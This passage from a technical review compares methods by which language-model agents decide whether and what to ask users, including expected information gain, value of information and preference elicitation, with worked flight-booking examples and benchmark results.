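The reply to the heavy metal question is almost as uncertain as the reply to "European?", but knowing who the person is would hardly help predict it. The agent would therefore learn almost nothing about the person's identity from the reply. If "European?" had not been among the drafts, an agent that scored questions only by the entropy of the reply would have asked about heavy metal, even though it would have learned more from "An artist?"

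BED-LLM scores a question using graded probabilities, but it departs from Bayes' rule when it updates on the reply. It either rejects a target or gives it the same weight as the others that remain. Two targets can therefore end up with equal weight even if the actual reply had a probability of 0.25 under one and 0.99 under the other. Choudhury and colleagues accept this because a full Bayesian update would need far more calls to the model.

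### Results on 20 questions

The researchers used three sets of 100 targets (animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things) and six language models, all released in 2024. They told the model the target's category but didn't give it a list of possible targets. A game counted as a success if the model's best guess at the end was right.

The experiments compared the full method with plain prompting, with prompting that asks the model to reason first, and with versions that each change one part of the method. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o and an average, calculated from the published results, over all 18 combinations of model and target set.

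| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Average of all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM, full EIG | 93% | 86% | 64% | 70.7% |
| Entropy of the reply only | 88% | 64% | 49% | 57.6% |
| Most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% | 55.4% |
| First formula instead of the second | 70% | 55% | 26% | 42.2% |
| Model reasons, then asks | 62% | 63% | 49% | 39.5% |
| Model picks from the same kind of drafts | 70% | 50% | 42% | 38.6% |
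| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% | 30.3% |
| Full EIG with an unchecked list | 25% | 52% | 19% | 26.8% |

The full method had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations. Each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the difference between 93% and 88% on animals could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the method's consistent lead across models and sets.

In the comparison with the model's own pick, the researchers gave the model a checked list and drafts produced in the same way as BED-LLM's, and asked it to choose the most informative draft. GPT-4o identified 70% of the animals this way, compared with 93% when the method calculated the EIG. GPT-4o-mini identified 47%, compared with 78% for the most even split and 88% for the full method. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' animal game, GPT-4o-mini did almost as well by picking from its own drafts as by sampling.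 The BED-LLM comparison is better evidence that a calculation can beat the model's judgement, at least for models of that generation.

Checking the list matters just as much. Without the check, GPT-4o did worse on animals than with plain prompting, even though the method still calculated the EIG. When the list is full of impossible targets, questions score well for separating those targets. The list also supplies the final guess, so part of BED-LLM's advantage over plain prompting comes from keeping track of the answers rather than from asking better questions. The versions that score only the reply's entropy or look for an even split use the same check, so comparing BED-LLM with them gives a fairer estimate of what the full EIG adds to the choice of question, about 13 to 15 points on average.

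The two formulas are equal only when all the probabilities come from one consistent set, and a language model's do not. This explains the first formula's poor results. Sampling a target and then predicting the reply gives different joint probabilities from predicting the reply and then sampling a target. Choudhury and colleagues recommend relying on the model's probabilities for the target or the reply, whichever is simpler, and in most conversations that is the reply.

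They also found that the model predicts replies better when given only the target and the question. Adding the conversation so far lowered the success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations they tried. This makes sense when the target contains everything relevant to the reply, as an animal's name does. If the target is an incomplete interpretation, predicting the reply might also require some of the conversation.

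In these results, the same language model asked and answered the questions, so it probably predicted the replies more accurately than it would predict a person's. BED-LLM kept its advantage in further games where one model questioned another, but none of the games involved people.

### Film preferences

A second test by Choudhury and colleagues is closer to the situation of an agent given a vague request. They took the film ratings of 200 real users and had OpenAI's o3 model write a paragraph describing each person's taste from them. A language model then played the user, with the profile hidden from the questioner. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above", before recommending ten films. The model playing the user rated each film from 1 to 5 for how well it fit the profile.

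Each possible interpretation was now a paragraph-long user profile, and the method worked with as few as five of them. Each turn, it compared eight draft questions, which the model wrote without seeing the profiles. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in the guessing game. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families.

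Scoring questions only by the entropy of the reply did not improve on plain prompting. In the animal game, most sensible questions have a definite answer once the target is known, but a description of someone's taste in films leaves many replies open. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking for the person's favourite ice cream, where the reply is very hard to predict but reveals nothing about films.

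These ratings are weak evidence about real users. A language model wrote the profiles, and another both answered the questions and judged the recommendations. A real person might give inconsistent answers, or might like a film that doesn't fit the description. The test also fixed the number of questions at five, so it can't show whether the better recommendations were worth the user's time.

### Measuring uncertainty over the final answers

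An agent can be uncertain about details that don't affect its work. Choudhury and colleagues note that if a user wants a program, the entropy of the program's output is probably a better measure than the entropy of its code.

*CLAIM* applies a similar idea to general requests such as "Recommend some coffee shops." Five different language models answer the request, and the method groups answers with similar meanings and calculates the entropy of the groups. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. If one disagrees, it is about 0.50 nats (0.72 bits), just above the level at which the method treats the request as possibly unclear. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model decides when this judgment conflicts with the entropy result. The two conflicted for 52% of the training requests, so disagreement between models is far from a complete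 test of ambiguity.

When a request is unclear, DeepSeek-V3 generates three clarifying questions and a simulated reply to each. The method then selects the question whose reply most reduces the entropy of the five models' answers.

This approximates EIG using one imagined reply per question instead of averaging over all the likely ones, so a question can win because its imagined reply happened to produce agreement. The measure is also coarse. Five answers can fall into groups in only seven ways, from complete agreement to complete disagreement, so ties between questions are likely. The models' answers may also keep differing for reasons unrelated to the request. For example, when asked for gift ideas, the models may list different gifts even when given the recipient and the budget.

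Still, the selection step had a large effect. The researchers used the method to build about 10,000 training examples and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. They trained a second version on examples whose questions had not been selected by their effect on entropy. The table shows how often each version's question concerned the missing detail marked in the test data, as judged by a language model.

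| Test set | Without selection by entropy | With selection by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test, synthetic requests | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| IN3, vague instructions for tasks | 50.5% | 71.6% |
| CLAMBER, general requests | 45.0% | 62.3% |

The two versions were much closer in deciding whether to ask at all, with accuracies of 79.6% and 77.7% on the first set, so the improvement was mainly in what they asked about. Further training by reinforcement learning produced the final CLAIM model, which scored slightly higher on the first and third sets but fell to 63.2% on IN3. CLAIM outperformed ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples, on the first and third sets but did worse on IN3. All these figures measure whether the question matched a reference, not whether the user would have received a better answer.

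*CLAIM* also compares two ways of producing the answers. Repeated samples from one model flagged only 34% of the IN3 requests as unclear, while single answers from five models flagged 73%. The true share was 88%. On the other two sets, the five models flagged too many requests and the single model flagged too few. An agent that samples from one model is likely to underestimate its uncertainty.

### Results on newer models

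Researchers have tested this kind of scoring on several models from late 2025 and 2026, though not on the strongest ones. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed list of 111 animals, objects, places and foods. Its starting method looked for a question that would split the remaining targets evenly, then removed every target that the answer contradicted. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this method identified 60.4% of the targets. A revised version allowed for unreliable answers by lowering the weight of a contradicted target instead of removing it, and stopped once one target reached 80% probability. The success rate rose to 90.1%, but the agent needed more replies to become confident, and the average game grew from 7.2 questions to 12.8.

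The researchers' method, CA-BED, combines graded answers with EIG and looks two questions ahead. It reached 82.9% in the same game. In a harder murder mystery with five suspects, it named the culprit in 46.0% of cases, compared with 33.0% for the softened even split and 27.6% for plain prompting. They repeated the guessing game with two small models.

| Model asking the questions | Plain prompting | Even split with graded answers | CA-BED |
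|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28.8% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 61.3% | 75.7% | 82.9% |

These gains are large, but they don't all come from better questions. The two scoring methods had the fixed list of targets, while the prompted model had only the conversation. Arnould and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate reasoning model, which named the right target in 94.6% of the games played by plain prompting and 85.6% of those played by CA-BED. In the murder mystery, the figures were 94.9% and 43.0%. The researchers suggest that the prompted model often guessed particular targets, which made its transcripts easier to interpret. Even so, much of the difference in success may have come from how the methods used the answers.

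Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. They ran BED-LLM on Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, with animals, plants, celebrities and countries as targets. BED-LLM did only modestly better than the same model reasoning without it, and in some categories it did worse than the model asking questions without any reasoning. Kriz and colleagues suspect that a small model can't list plausible targets or predict the replies well enough for the calculation to help.

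Model size can't be the whole explanation, because BED-LLM raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on animals from 8% to 63% in the original tests. In those tests, though, Llama was predicting its own replies. Kriz and colleagues were also testing a rival approach that uses EIG as a training reward, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) also does. Because the results disagree, it is risky to assume that the method will help a new model before testing it.

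Pedrozo and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning gained more information per question, especially early in the game. Explicit scoring may therefore improve these models less.

### What the calculation costs

With 15 targets and 15 drafts, BED-LLM needs 225 sets of reply probabilities per turn, plus the calls to write and check the list. Choudhury and colleagues timed each method on all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B.

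| Method | Total time for 100 games |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 26 minutes |
| Model reasons, then asks | 35 minutes |
| Model picks from the drafts | 45 minutes |
| BED-LLM, full EIG | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| Most even split | 2 hours 31 minutes |
| Entropy of the reply only | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| First formula instead of the second | 41 hours 14 minutes |

BED-LLM took five to six times as long as plain prompting. It took no longer than the two simpler scores, because the second term of the formula reuses the same reply probabilities. An agent that already samples interpretations to find an even split can therefore calculate the full EIG in almost no extra time. The first formula took about 17 times as long as the second and gave worse results.

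The time varies greatly with the set-up. Kriz and colleagues measured 2,376 seconds, or about 40 minutes, for a single game of BED-LLM on Gemma, and 39 seconds for their trained model. Choudhury and colleagues' total works out to about a minute and a half per game. Differences in hardware and in how many calls run at once could explain much of the variation, so these figures don't predict the delay for another agent. A wait of several minutes before each question would be unacceptable for booking a flight, however good the question. *CLAIM* avoids the delay by running its comparisons only while building the training data. That stage takes up to 25 model calls per unclear request, while the finished model needs only one.

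An agent can also save time by using a shorter list of targets. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined in detail, five draft questions ranked in the same order with ten targets as with 85. The scores were still changing at ten targets, but the agent only needs to know which question ranks first. Arnould and colleagues store the reply probabilities and reuse them whenever the same question and target come up again.

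The researchers also had to get those probabilities by asking the model to write its estimates as numbers, because many current models either don't provide their word probabilities or put nearly all the weight on one word. This makes the method usable with more models, but the EIG is then only as accurate as the model's stated estimates of how people will reply.

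## Scoring questions by how much they improve the decision

Expected information gain ranks the seat question above the day question because, unlike the value of information, it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be for the user.

### The formula

For any belief *b*, let V(*b*) be the expected outcome of the agent's best action under that belief. The value of a question is

VoI = Σ P(*a*) × V(*b*ₐ) − V(*b*),

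where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*, and *b*ₐ is the belief after the answer *a*. When the agent measures outcomes as losses, VoI is the average amount by which the answer lowers the smallest loss it can expect. The question cost is not part of VoI, so the agent subtracts it afterwards.

A question has no value if the agent would take the same action after every answer. Suppose the agent asks the Berlin user, "Do you have to work late the day before the meeting?" It expects a "no" with probability 0.75, and a "no" would make evening arrival certain. A "yes" would lower the probability of evening arrival from 90% to 60%. On average, the answer would remove 0.23 bits, about half, of the agent's uncertainty about the day. But the agent would book the evening flight either way, and it would be wrong 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% of the time, the same as if it had never asked.

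*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline may settle the matter.

VoI is never negative for an agent that updates its belief correctly and has the same actions available before and after the answer, because the agent can always ignore the answer and act as it had planned. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this by showing that the expected payoff of any fixed action, averaged over the answers, is the same as it was before the question. Choosing the best action after each answer therefore does at least as well on average, and it does better only if different answers call for different actions. A question with no value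 on its own may still be useful together with another one, which matters when an agent plans several questions ahead.

### Which question to ask about the Berlin flight

If the agent asks nothing, its best choice is an evening flight with either seat. This booking has a 10% chance of being on the wrong day, which adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the expected loss, and a 50% chance of having the wrong seat, which adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The total expected loss is 2.5.

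The answer to the seat question would remove the 0.5, so the question has a VoI of 0.5. The day question has a VoI of 2, since after either answer the agent would book the right day and could only get the seat wrong. Subtracting the question cost of 0.6 leaves 1.4 for the day question and −0.1 for the seat question.

| Plan | Expected loss from the ticket | Question cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
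| Ask nothing | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ask only about the seat | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Ask only about the day | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Ask both | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The agent should ask about the day, then guess the seat. An agent that used EIG to choose its question and had time for only one would ask about the seat, and the user would be slightly worse off than if it had asked nothing.

### How accurate the numbers need to be

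The agent can often decide whether to ask from a rough idea of the stakes, without knowing that a wrong day is exactly 20 times as bad as a wrong seat. It only needs to judge whether a mistake would lose more than a threshold amount. With a 10% chance of getting the day wrong, the day question is worth asking if a wrong day loses more than 6 units. The seat question is worth asking only if a wrong seat loses more than 1.2 units.

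The decision is more sensitive to the agent's belief. If the agent put the probability of evening arrival at 98% when 90% was right, it would value the day question at 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and book without asking, leaving the user with the full expected loss of 2.5. An agent that is overconfident about a detail asks about it too little.

Unreliable answers also lower VoI, and can reduce it to zero while EIG is still positive. If the user gives the wrong day 5% of the time, the day question's VoI falls from 2 to 1. Above 7%, it is too low to justify asking. At 10%, a reply of "that morning" would leave the two days equally likely, so the agent would have no reason to change its booking and the question's VoI would be zero, even though its EIG would be 0.21 bits.

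These sums assume that the agent finds the best action once it has the answer. A language model that writes its own actions may not. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a bound for this case. Let *D* be the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs, and suppose each action the model drafts comes within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. An agent that drafts *K* actions and picks the best of them falls short of the ideal by at most

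ε + (*D* − ε) × δ^*K*

on average. With payoffs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the possible shortfall is about 0.34 for a single draft and 0.05 for five. An agent that writes only one draft may therefore waste a valuable answer.

Huang and colleagues define a question's "residual query value" as the average result when a particular agent asks it minus the average result when the same agent carries on by itself, which may include asking questions unprompted. This value can be negative even when there is no penalty for asking, because the agent may misuse the answer. Measuring it requires comparing two sets of trial runs, so it needs an environment where the same task can be restarted many times.

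### Estimating the value with a language model

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues published a method that estimates the terms of the VoI formula by prompting an existing model. On each turn, the method prompts the model for its probabilities over the possible intents and for a few yes/no or multiple-choice questions. The model then predicts the reply to each question under each intent, which gives the probability of every reply. For each reply, the method adds the imagined exchange to the conversation and prompts the model for its probabilities again. It uses these to calculate the expected utility of the best action, averages over the replies, and subtracts the utility of acting now. The result minus the question cost determines whether the agent asks a question and which one.

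The researchers tested this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user had in mind;
- diagnosing one of 15 conditions, starting from records of real conversations between doctors and patients;
- choosing one of three flights for a user whose five previous choices the agent could see, where each flight had eight features such as price and number of stops;
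- buying a product in a simulated online shop from a request with details such as colour or size removed.

They compared the method with an agent that never asked, one that always asked a fixed number of questions, one told to ask when unsure, and one that asked until its stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold and reported the best. This favours those two baselines, since a real agent would have to pick its setting before seeing the results.

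They combined the animal and medical tasks into one score and varied the question cost. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Its score | VoI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
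| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The main argument for VoI is that the same rule works across a range of costs without tuning, whereas the best baseline changes from row to row. But at a cost of 0.10, VoI trailed a well-chosen confidence threshold, and at 0.20 it did worse than asking nothing. An agent with accurate probabilities would ask only when the expected improvement exceeded the cost, so on average it would not do worse than asking nothing. Unless chance explains the last row, the model must have overestimated what its questions were worth.

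One possible reason is that the model restates its probabilities after each imagined reply instead of applying Bayes' rule. Suppose the Berlin agent considers asking whether the meeting is important, and the model raises the probability of evening arrival from 90% to 95% whether the imagined reply is "yes" or "no". These probabilities are inconsistent, because if both replies justify 95%, the agent should already be at 95% before asking. The question would still appear to halve the expected loss from a wrong day, so the agent would ask it. Dong and colleagues do not test for this error.

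The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the appendix and the main table give different results for the same model and tasks. At a cost of 0.05, VoI leads the best baseline by 1.36 in the main table but by only 0.26 in the appendix. At a cost of 0.01, its lead in the appendix is 1.42. The appendix figures are consistent with a score that adds ten animal games to one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20 before costs, so even the larger leads are moderate.

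With GPT-4.1, VoI was most useful for recommending flights. At the lowest cost, it earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, while an agent that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to earn the same reward. In the online shop, VoI tied with the best confidence threshold at a cost of 0.01. At 0.05 it scored 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 earned by asking nothing. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. Their tables show it scoring lower in at least four, though some of the gaps are small enough to call a tie.

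Two example games show how the stakes affect when the agent stops. Both had a question cost of 0.05, but a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. After nine questions, the medical agent was 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there. The VoI calculation put the value of another question at 0.70, so the agent continued, and after 13 questions it settled on constipation. In the animal game, the agent correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident. The 90% threshold would have required 17 questions. The researchers chose these games as illustrations, so they don't show how often the rule helps.

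Several simplifications limit what the tests can show about ordinary requests. Dong and colleagues say they used a predefined set of actions and questions to study the choice among them. Most users don't supply such a set, so the quality of the drafted actions and questions would also matter. Using closed answers keeps the sum over replies short but rules out open questions, which a user might answer with something nobody had listed. Every question carries the same penalty, whether it is the first or the tenth, and whether the user can answer from memory or has to look for a document. The stated probabilities were also less accurate for medical diagnoses, the task with the higher stakes, than for animals, where they were reasonably accurate.

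### Counting every wrong action the same

An agent that calls software tools can use a simpler version of VoI that needs no estimate of the stakes. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al., 2026) describes SAGE-Agent, which keeps its uncertainty in a table of tool parameters. The table can make a question unnecessary. If the user says "call Alex from work" and the contacts include two people named Alex, an agent that looks only at the wording might ask which one, but SAGE-Agent can detect that only one of them has a work number.

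The language model proposes a few possible tool calls and marks the values it doesn't know. A known value has a certainty of 1. The system treats all possibilities for a missing value as equally likely, so a value with *n* possibilities has a certainty of 1/*n*. The certainty is close to zero when the possibilities are unlimited, as with a message the user wants to send. The certainty of a whole call is the product of the certainties of its values. In the Berlin booking, each of the four tickets would have a certainty of ½ × ½ = ¼.

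Suri and colleagues score a question by its expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The term usually means the value of learning the whole truth, but here it is the value of a fully reliable answer to one question. A question divides the possible calls into groups, one for each answer. The system adds up the highest certainty in each group and subtracts the highest certainty overall:

EVPI = Σ (highest certainty in each group) − (highest certainty among all calls).

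This is the expected rise in the chance that the agent's top choice is exactly right. It equals VoI when a correct call is worth 1 and every incorrect call is worth 0. Those values are reasonable if any wrong parameter makes the whole call fail, but they ignore how bad each failure is. For the Berlin booking with the 90/10 belief about the day, the formula gives the seat question 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45 and the day question 0.45 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.05. With the system's own equal certainties, both score 0.25. The day question doesn't score higher in either case, although it matters far more to the user.

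The agent subtracts a repetition penalty from each question's score, equal to λ times the number of earlier questions about the same parameters. Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which is large compared with the possible scores. After each reply, the agent removes the values that the reply rules out from the table and recalculates. It stops asking when the best remaining score is less than a tenth of the certainty of its top choice, when that certainty is high enough, or when it reaches its question limit.

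The system was tested on ClarifyBench, a set of 716 tasks involving documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and files. A language model played the user. Coverage is the percentage of tool calls that had all the right parameters. These are the results with GPT-4o.

| Method | Coverage, ambiguous requests | Questions, ambiguous requests | Questions, complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that may ask at any time | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
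| Kobalczyk and colleagues' sampling method | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 |
| Prompt to look for ambiguity before acting | 54.3% | 2.07 | 2.14 |
| Prompt that includes the parameter table | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

The reduction in questions is large and also appears with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The improvement in coverage is less certain. SAGE-Agent beat the prompt with the same parameter table by 4 percentage points, but individual results varied by more than 20 points around each average, so with about 210 ambiguous tasks the lead could be due to chance. The advertised gain of 7 to 39% is relative to the baselines' coverage and equals 4 to 17 percentage points.

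It is unclear how much of this comes from EVPI, because no version of the system used the same table with a different score. The repetition penalty was tested separately. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18 to 27% and changed the accuracy measures by less than 3%, so many of the questions it removed were repetitive. Even with the penalty, SAGE-Agent asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete.

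### The two scores side by side

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the most direct comparison of VoI and EIG. They built two versions of an agent that listed intents, drafted questions and penalized messages in the same way. The VoI version scored each question by the expected quality of the agent's final answer, and the EIG version scored it by the expected drop in entropy. Both answered ambiguous factual queries, and another model graded each final answer from 0 to 1. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit and a growing penalty beyond it. The table shows four of the seven settings they tried with Llama-3.1-8B.

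| Free words per message (agent / user) | VoI: questions | VoI: grade | EIG: questions | EIG: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 0.544 | 5.32 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 0.550 | 8.18 | 0.529 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 0.553 | 9.06 | 0.536 |

These results suggest that the main benefit of VoI is in deciding when to stop asking questions. The grades are close throughout, and the grading model agreed with people on only 41 of the 57 pairs of answers in which they preferred one. The number of questions differs much more. As the penalty per message fell, the EIG version kept asking to become more certain, while the VoI version stopped when it no longer expected a better answer. When users could correct a wrong answer, the EIG version got a slightly higher grade than the VoI version (0.577 compared with 0.569), but needed 6.9 questions and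 corrections, compared with 3.6 for the VoI version.

Neither score was clearly necessary for good answers with this small model. An agent prompted to reason before each step earned 0.541 after 3.8 questions, about the same as the VoI version after a similar number of questions. It also used at most a quarter as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). But with GPT-5.4-mini, agents prompted this way asked very few questions and gave worse answers than the VoI version.

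Tests with a single final answer can't show some of EIG's advantages. To calculate VoI, the agent needs a list of actions and an estimate of how good each would be under each interpretation. At the start of a long task, it may have neither. Suppose a user asks for help planning a month abroad. Whether an employer is paying could affect the flights, hotels, insurance and dozens of choices the agent hasn't thought of yet. If the agent calculates VoI for the first booking alone, it will undervalue asking who is paying. EIG scores the question by how much the answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, whatever the agent later uses the answer for.

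Because EIG is this general, it also rewards questions whose answers the agent will never use. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' framework, EIG is the VoI for an agent whose only task is to state its probabilities and whose payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Such an agent gains as much from raising its probability for the right seat from 25% to 50% as from doing the same for the right day. EIG therefore suits a user who wants the agent to know them well, but not one who only wants it to book a ticket.

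An agent that knows the possible actions and has even a rough idea of the stakes should probably use VoI. Otherwise, EIG is a reasonable substitute as long as the agent first discards questions about details that could not affect the task. Some tasks fall in between because the user cares about the result but can't put a number on it. The agent can then ask the user to compare possible results, and score those questions by how much regret they would prevent.

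### Questions that are better for every decision

Sometimes the agent can rank two questions without knowing the stakes. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one question is at least as good as another for every decision if someone who had only the answer to the first could imitate the answer to the second, adding random errors if necessary. If no such imitation is possible, the second question is better for some decision.

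For example, "What time do you want to arrive?" is at least as good as "Do you want to arrive before noon?", because anyone who knows the time also knows whether it is before noon. A clearly worded question about the day is at least as good as a confusing one that leads 10% of users to give the wrong day, because changing a random tenth of the clear answers to wrong days would imitate the confusing version. In both cases, the better question has at least as high a VoI whatever the losses are, and therefore at least as high an EIG, since EIG is the VoI for one particular payoff.

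Most pairs of questions can't be ranked this way. For example, knowing the seat doesn't help work out the day, or the reverse. With the original losses, the day question is worth 2 and the seat question 0.5. If the loss were 20 for a wrong seat and 1 for a wrong day, perhaps because the user has a bad leg and is free all week, the seat question would be worth 10 and the day question 0.1. Each question's EIG would be the same in both cases, so a higher EIG doesn't show that a question is better for the decision.

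Blackwell's result still helps narrow down the draft questions. If the answer to one draft would also settle another, and both take the same effort to answer, the agent can drop the less informative one before estimating any losses. But the theorem doesn't account for the effort of answering, and a more detailed question often takes longer to answer. A user who knows at once that they want to arrive before noon may have to check a calendar to give an exact time.

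## Asking about preferences instead of facts

A user booking a flight can probably tell an agent which day they want to arrive. It is harder for them to say whether a direct flight is worth a higher fare, because that depends on how they trade money against convenience, which they may never have put into words. *Active preference elicitation* means learning such trade-offs from a few questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Researchers in decision support, marketing and robotics worked on this problem long before language models could hold a conversation.

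### Weights, comparisons and mistakes

The usual model gives every option a score on each of several attributes, such as price and convenience. An option's utility is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight the user gives that attribute. The agent can look up the scores but doesn't know the weights, so each possible set of weights takes the place of an interpretation.

Suppose the Berlin agent has settled the day and found two suitable flights. Each flight has a price score and a convenience score from 0 to 1, and a higher price score means a cheaper ticket. The weight on price is *w*, and the weight on convenience is 1 − *w*.

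| Flight | Price score | Convenience score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.4*w* |
| Connecting | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.6*w* |

The direct flight is better by 0.8 − *w*, so the best booking changes only when the weight on price passes 0.8. The agent has no information about this user's weight and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Few people could state their weight on price, but most could choose between two flights. Many methods therefore use comparison questions of the form "A or B?" Each comparison divides the possible weights at the point where the two options are equally good. If one flight is better on price by as much as the other is better on convenience, the dividing point is 0.5. The options can be real or made up, so the agent can put the dividing point at any weight.

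People sometimes pick the option they like less, especially when the two are close. A standard choice rule, the Bradley–Terry model, allows for this. It gives the probability that the user picks A over B as

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B) ÷ *T*)),

where *u* is utility and *T* sets how error-prone the user is. With *T* at 0.1, a user whose weight on price is 0.5 finds the direct flight better by 0.3 and picks it 95% of the time. A user with a weight of 0.75 finds it better by only 0.05 and picks it 62% of the time.

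### Where to divide the weights

If the user makes no mistakes, the agent can compare dividing points as follows.

| Dividing point | Information | Chance that the answer settles the booking | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 70% | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 100% | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 10% | 0.015 |

Asking whether the weight is above or below 0.5 yields the most information about it, a full bit. If the weight is below 0.5, the direct flight is certainly best. If it is above 0.5, it could still be on either side of 0.8, but its average is 0.75, so the agent would book the direct flight anyway. Because the answer never changes the booking, the question has no value on its own.

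Dividing at 0.8 yields less information but always settles which flight to book. The two real flights are equally good at that weight, so the agent can ask about them without inventing any others: "Would you prefer the direct flight or the cheaper one with a connection?"

The value of 0.020 is small because only a fifth of the possible users would want the connecting flight, and none of them would lose more than 0.2 by taking the direct one. Mistakes reduce the value further. With *T* at 0.1, the same question yields 0.35 bits and has a VoI of about 0.007.

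### Choosing questions by expected utility

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied the value of information to a much more serious choice. Two prenatal tests for Down's syndrome raise the risk of miscarriage, the more accurate one by more. Which test a woman should have, if any, depends heavily on how she feels about each possible outcome. Clinicians often avoided the problem by recommending testing to every woman over 35, which the researchers considered rarely suitable for all of them.

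Their method starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from people who have faced the same choice. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, then estimates how much utility the patient would lose on average by following it instead of the strategy that is best for her. If this loss is below a set threshold, the method stops asking questions. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats the process.

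Each question is a *standard gamble*. The patient chooses between having one outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Her choice shows whether the utility of the certain outcome is above or below *p*, on a scale where the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0. The usual procedure repeats the question with different values of *p* until her answer changes. Chajewska and colleagues ask once and then often move to another outcome, because they need only enough information to choose a strategy.

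They also prove that the best value of *p* is always one at which the best strategy changes, like 0.8 in the flight example. So the agent only has to check a limited number of dividing points for each outcome.

They tested the method on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women, estimating the distribution from four-fifths of them and testing on the rest. The model had 108 outcomes. With a loose threshold, the method needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its advice fell short of the best strategy by an average of 0.01 to 0.04. With a stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average shortfall was at most 0.015. Some cases took 16 questions, and the worst shortfall under the loose threshold was 0.28.

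These are few questions for such a large model, but the test assumed the recorded utilities were correct. Chajewska and colleagues themselves describe such records as error-prone, and report that a significant share of people answer standard gambles inconsistently even after training.

### When one question is never enough

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that scoring one question at a time can lead an agent to ask nothing when it should ask several. In his example, six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the agent doesn't know which two the user prefers. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75 or one of six gambles, each of which gives one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability.

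Without any answers, each gamble is worth about 0.35, so the agent should take the safe option. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the user loves it, two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725, just below the safe option. If the user dislikes that outcome, four pairs remain and the gambles are worth even less. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has a VoI of zero. Yet two or three accurate answers would identify the pair and raise the result to 0.95. After subtracting the example's penalty of 0.02 per question, the user would end up about 0.15 better off.

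Boutilier's solution is to treat elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for planning when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step, the agent can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make the final decision. The value of a question then includes the value of the questions that could follow it.

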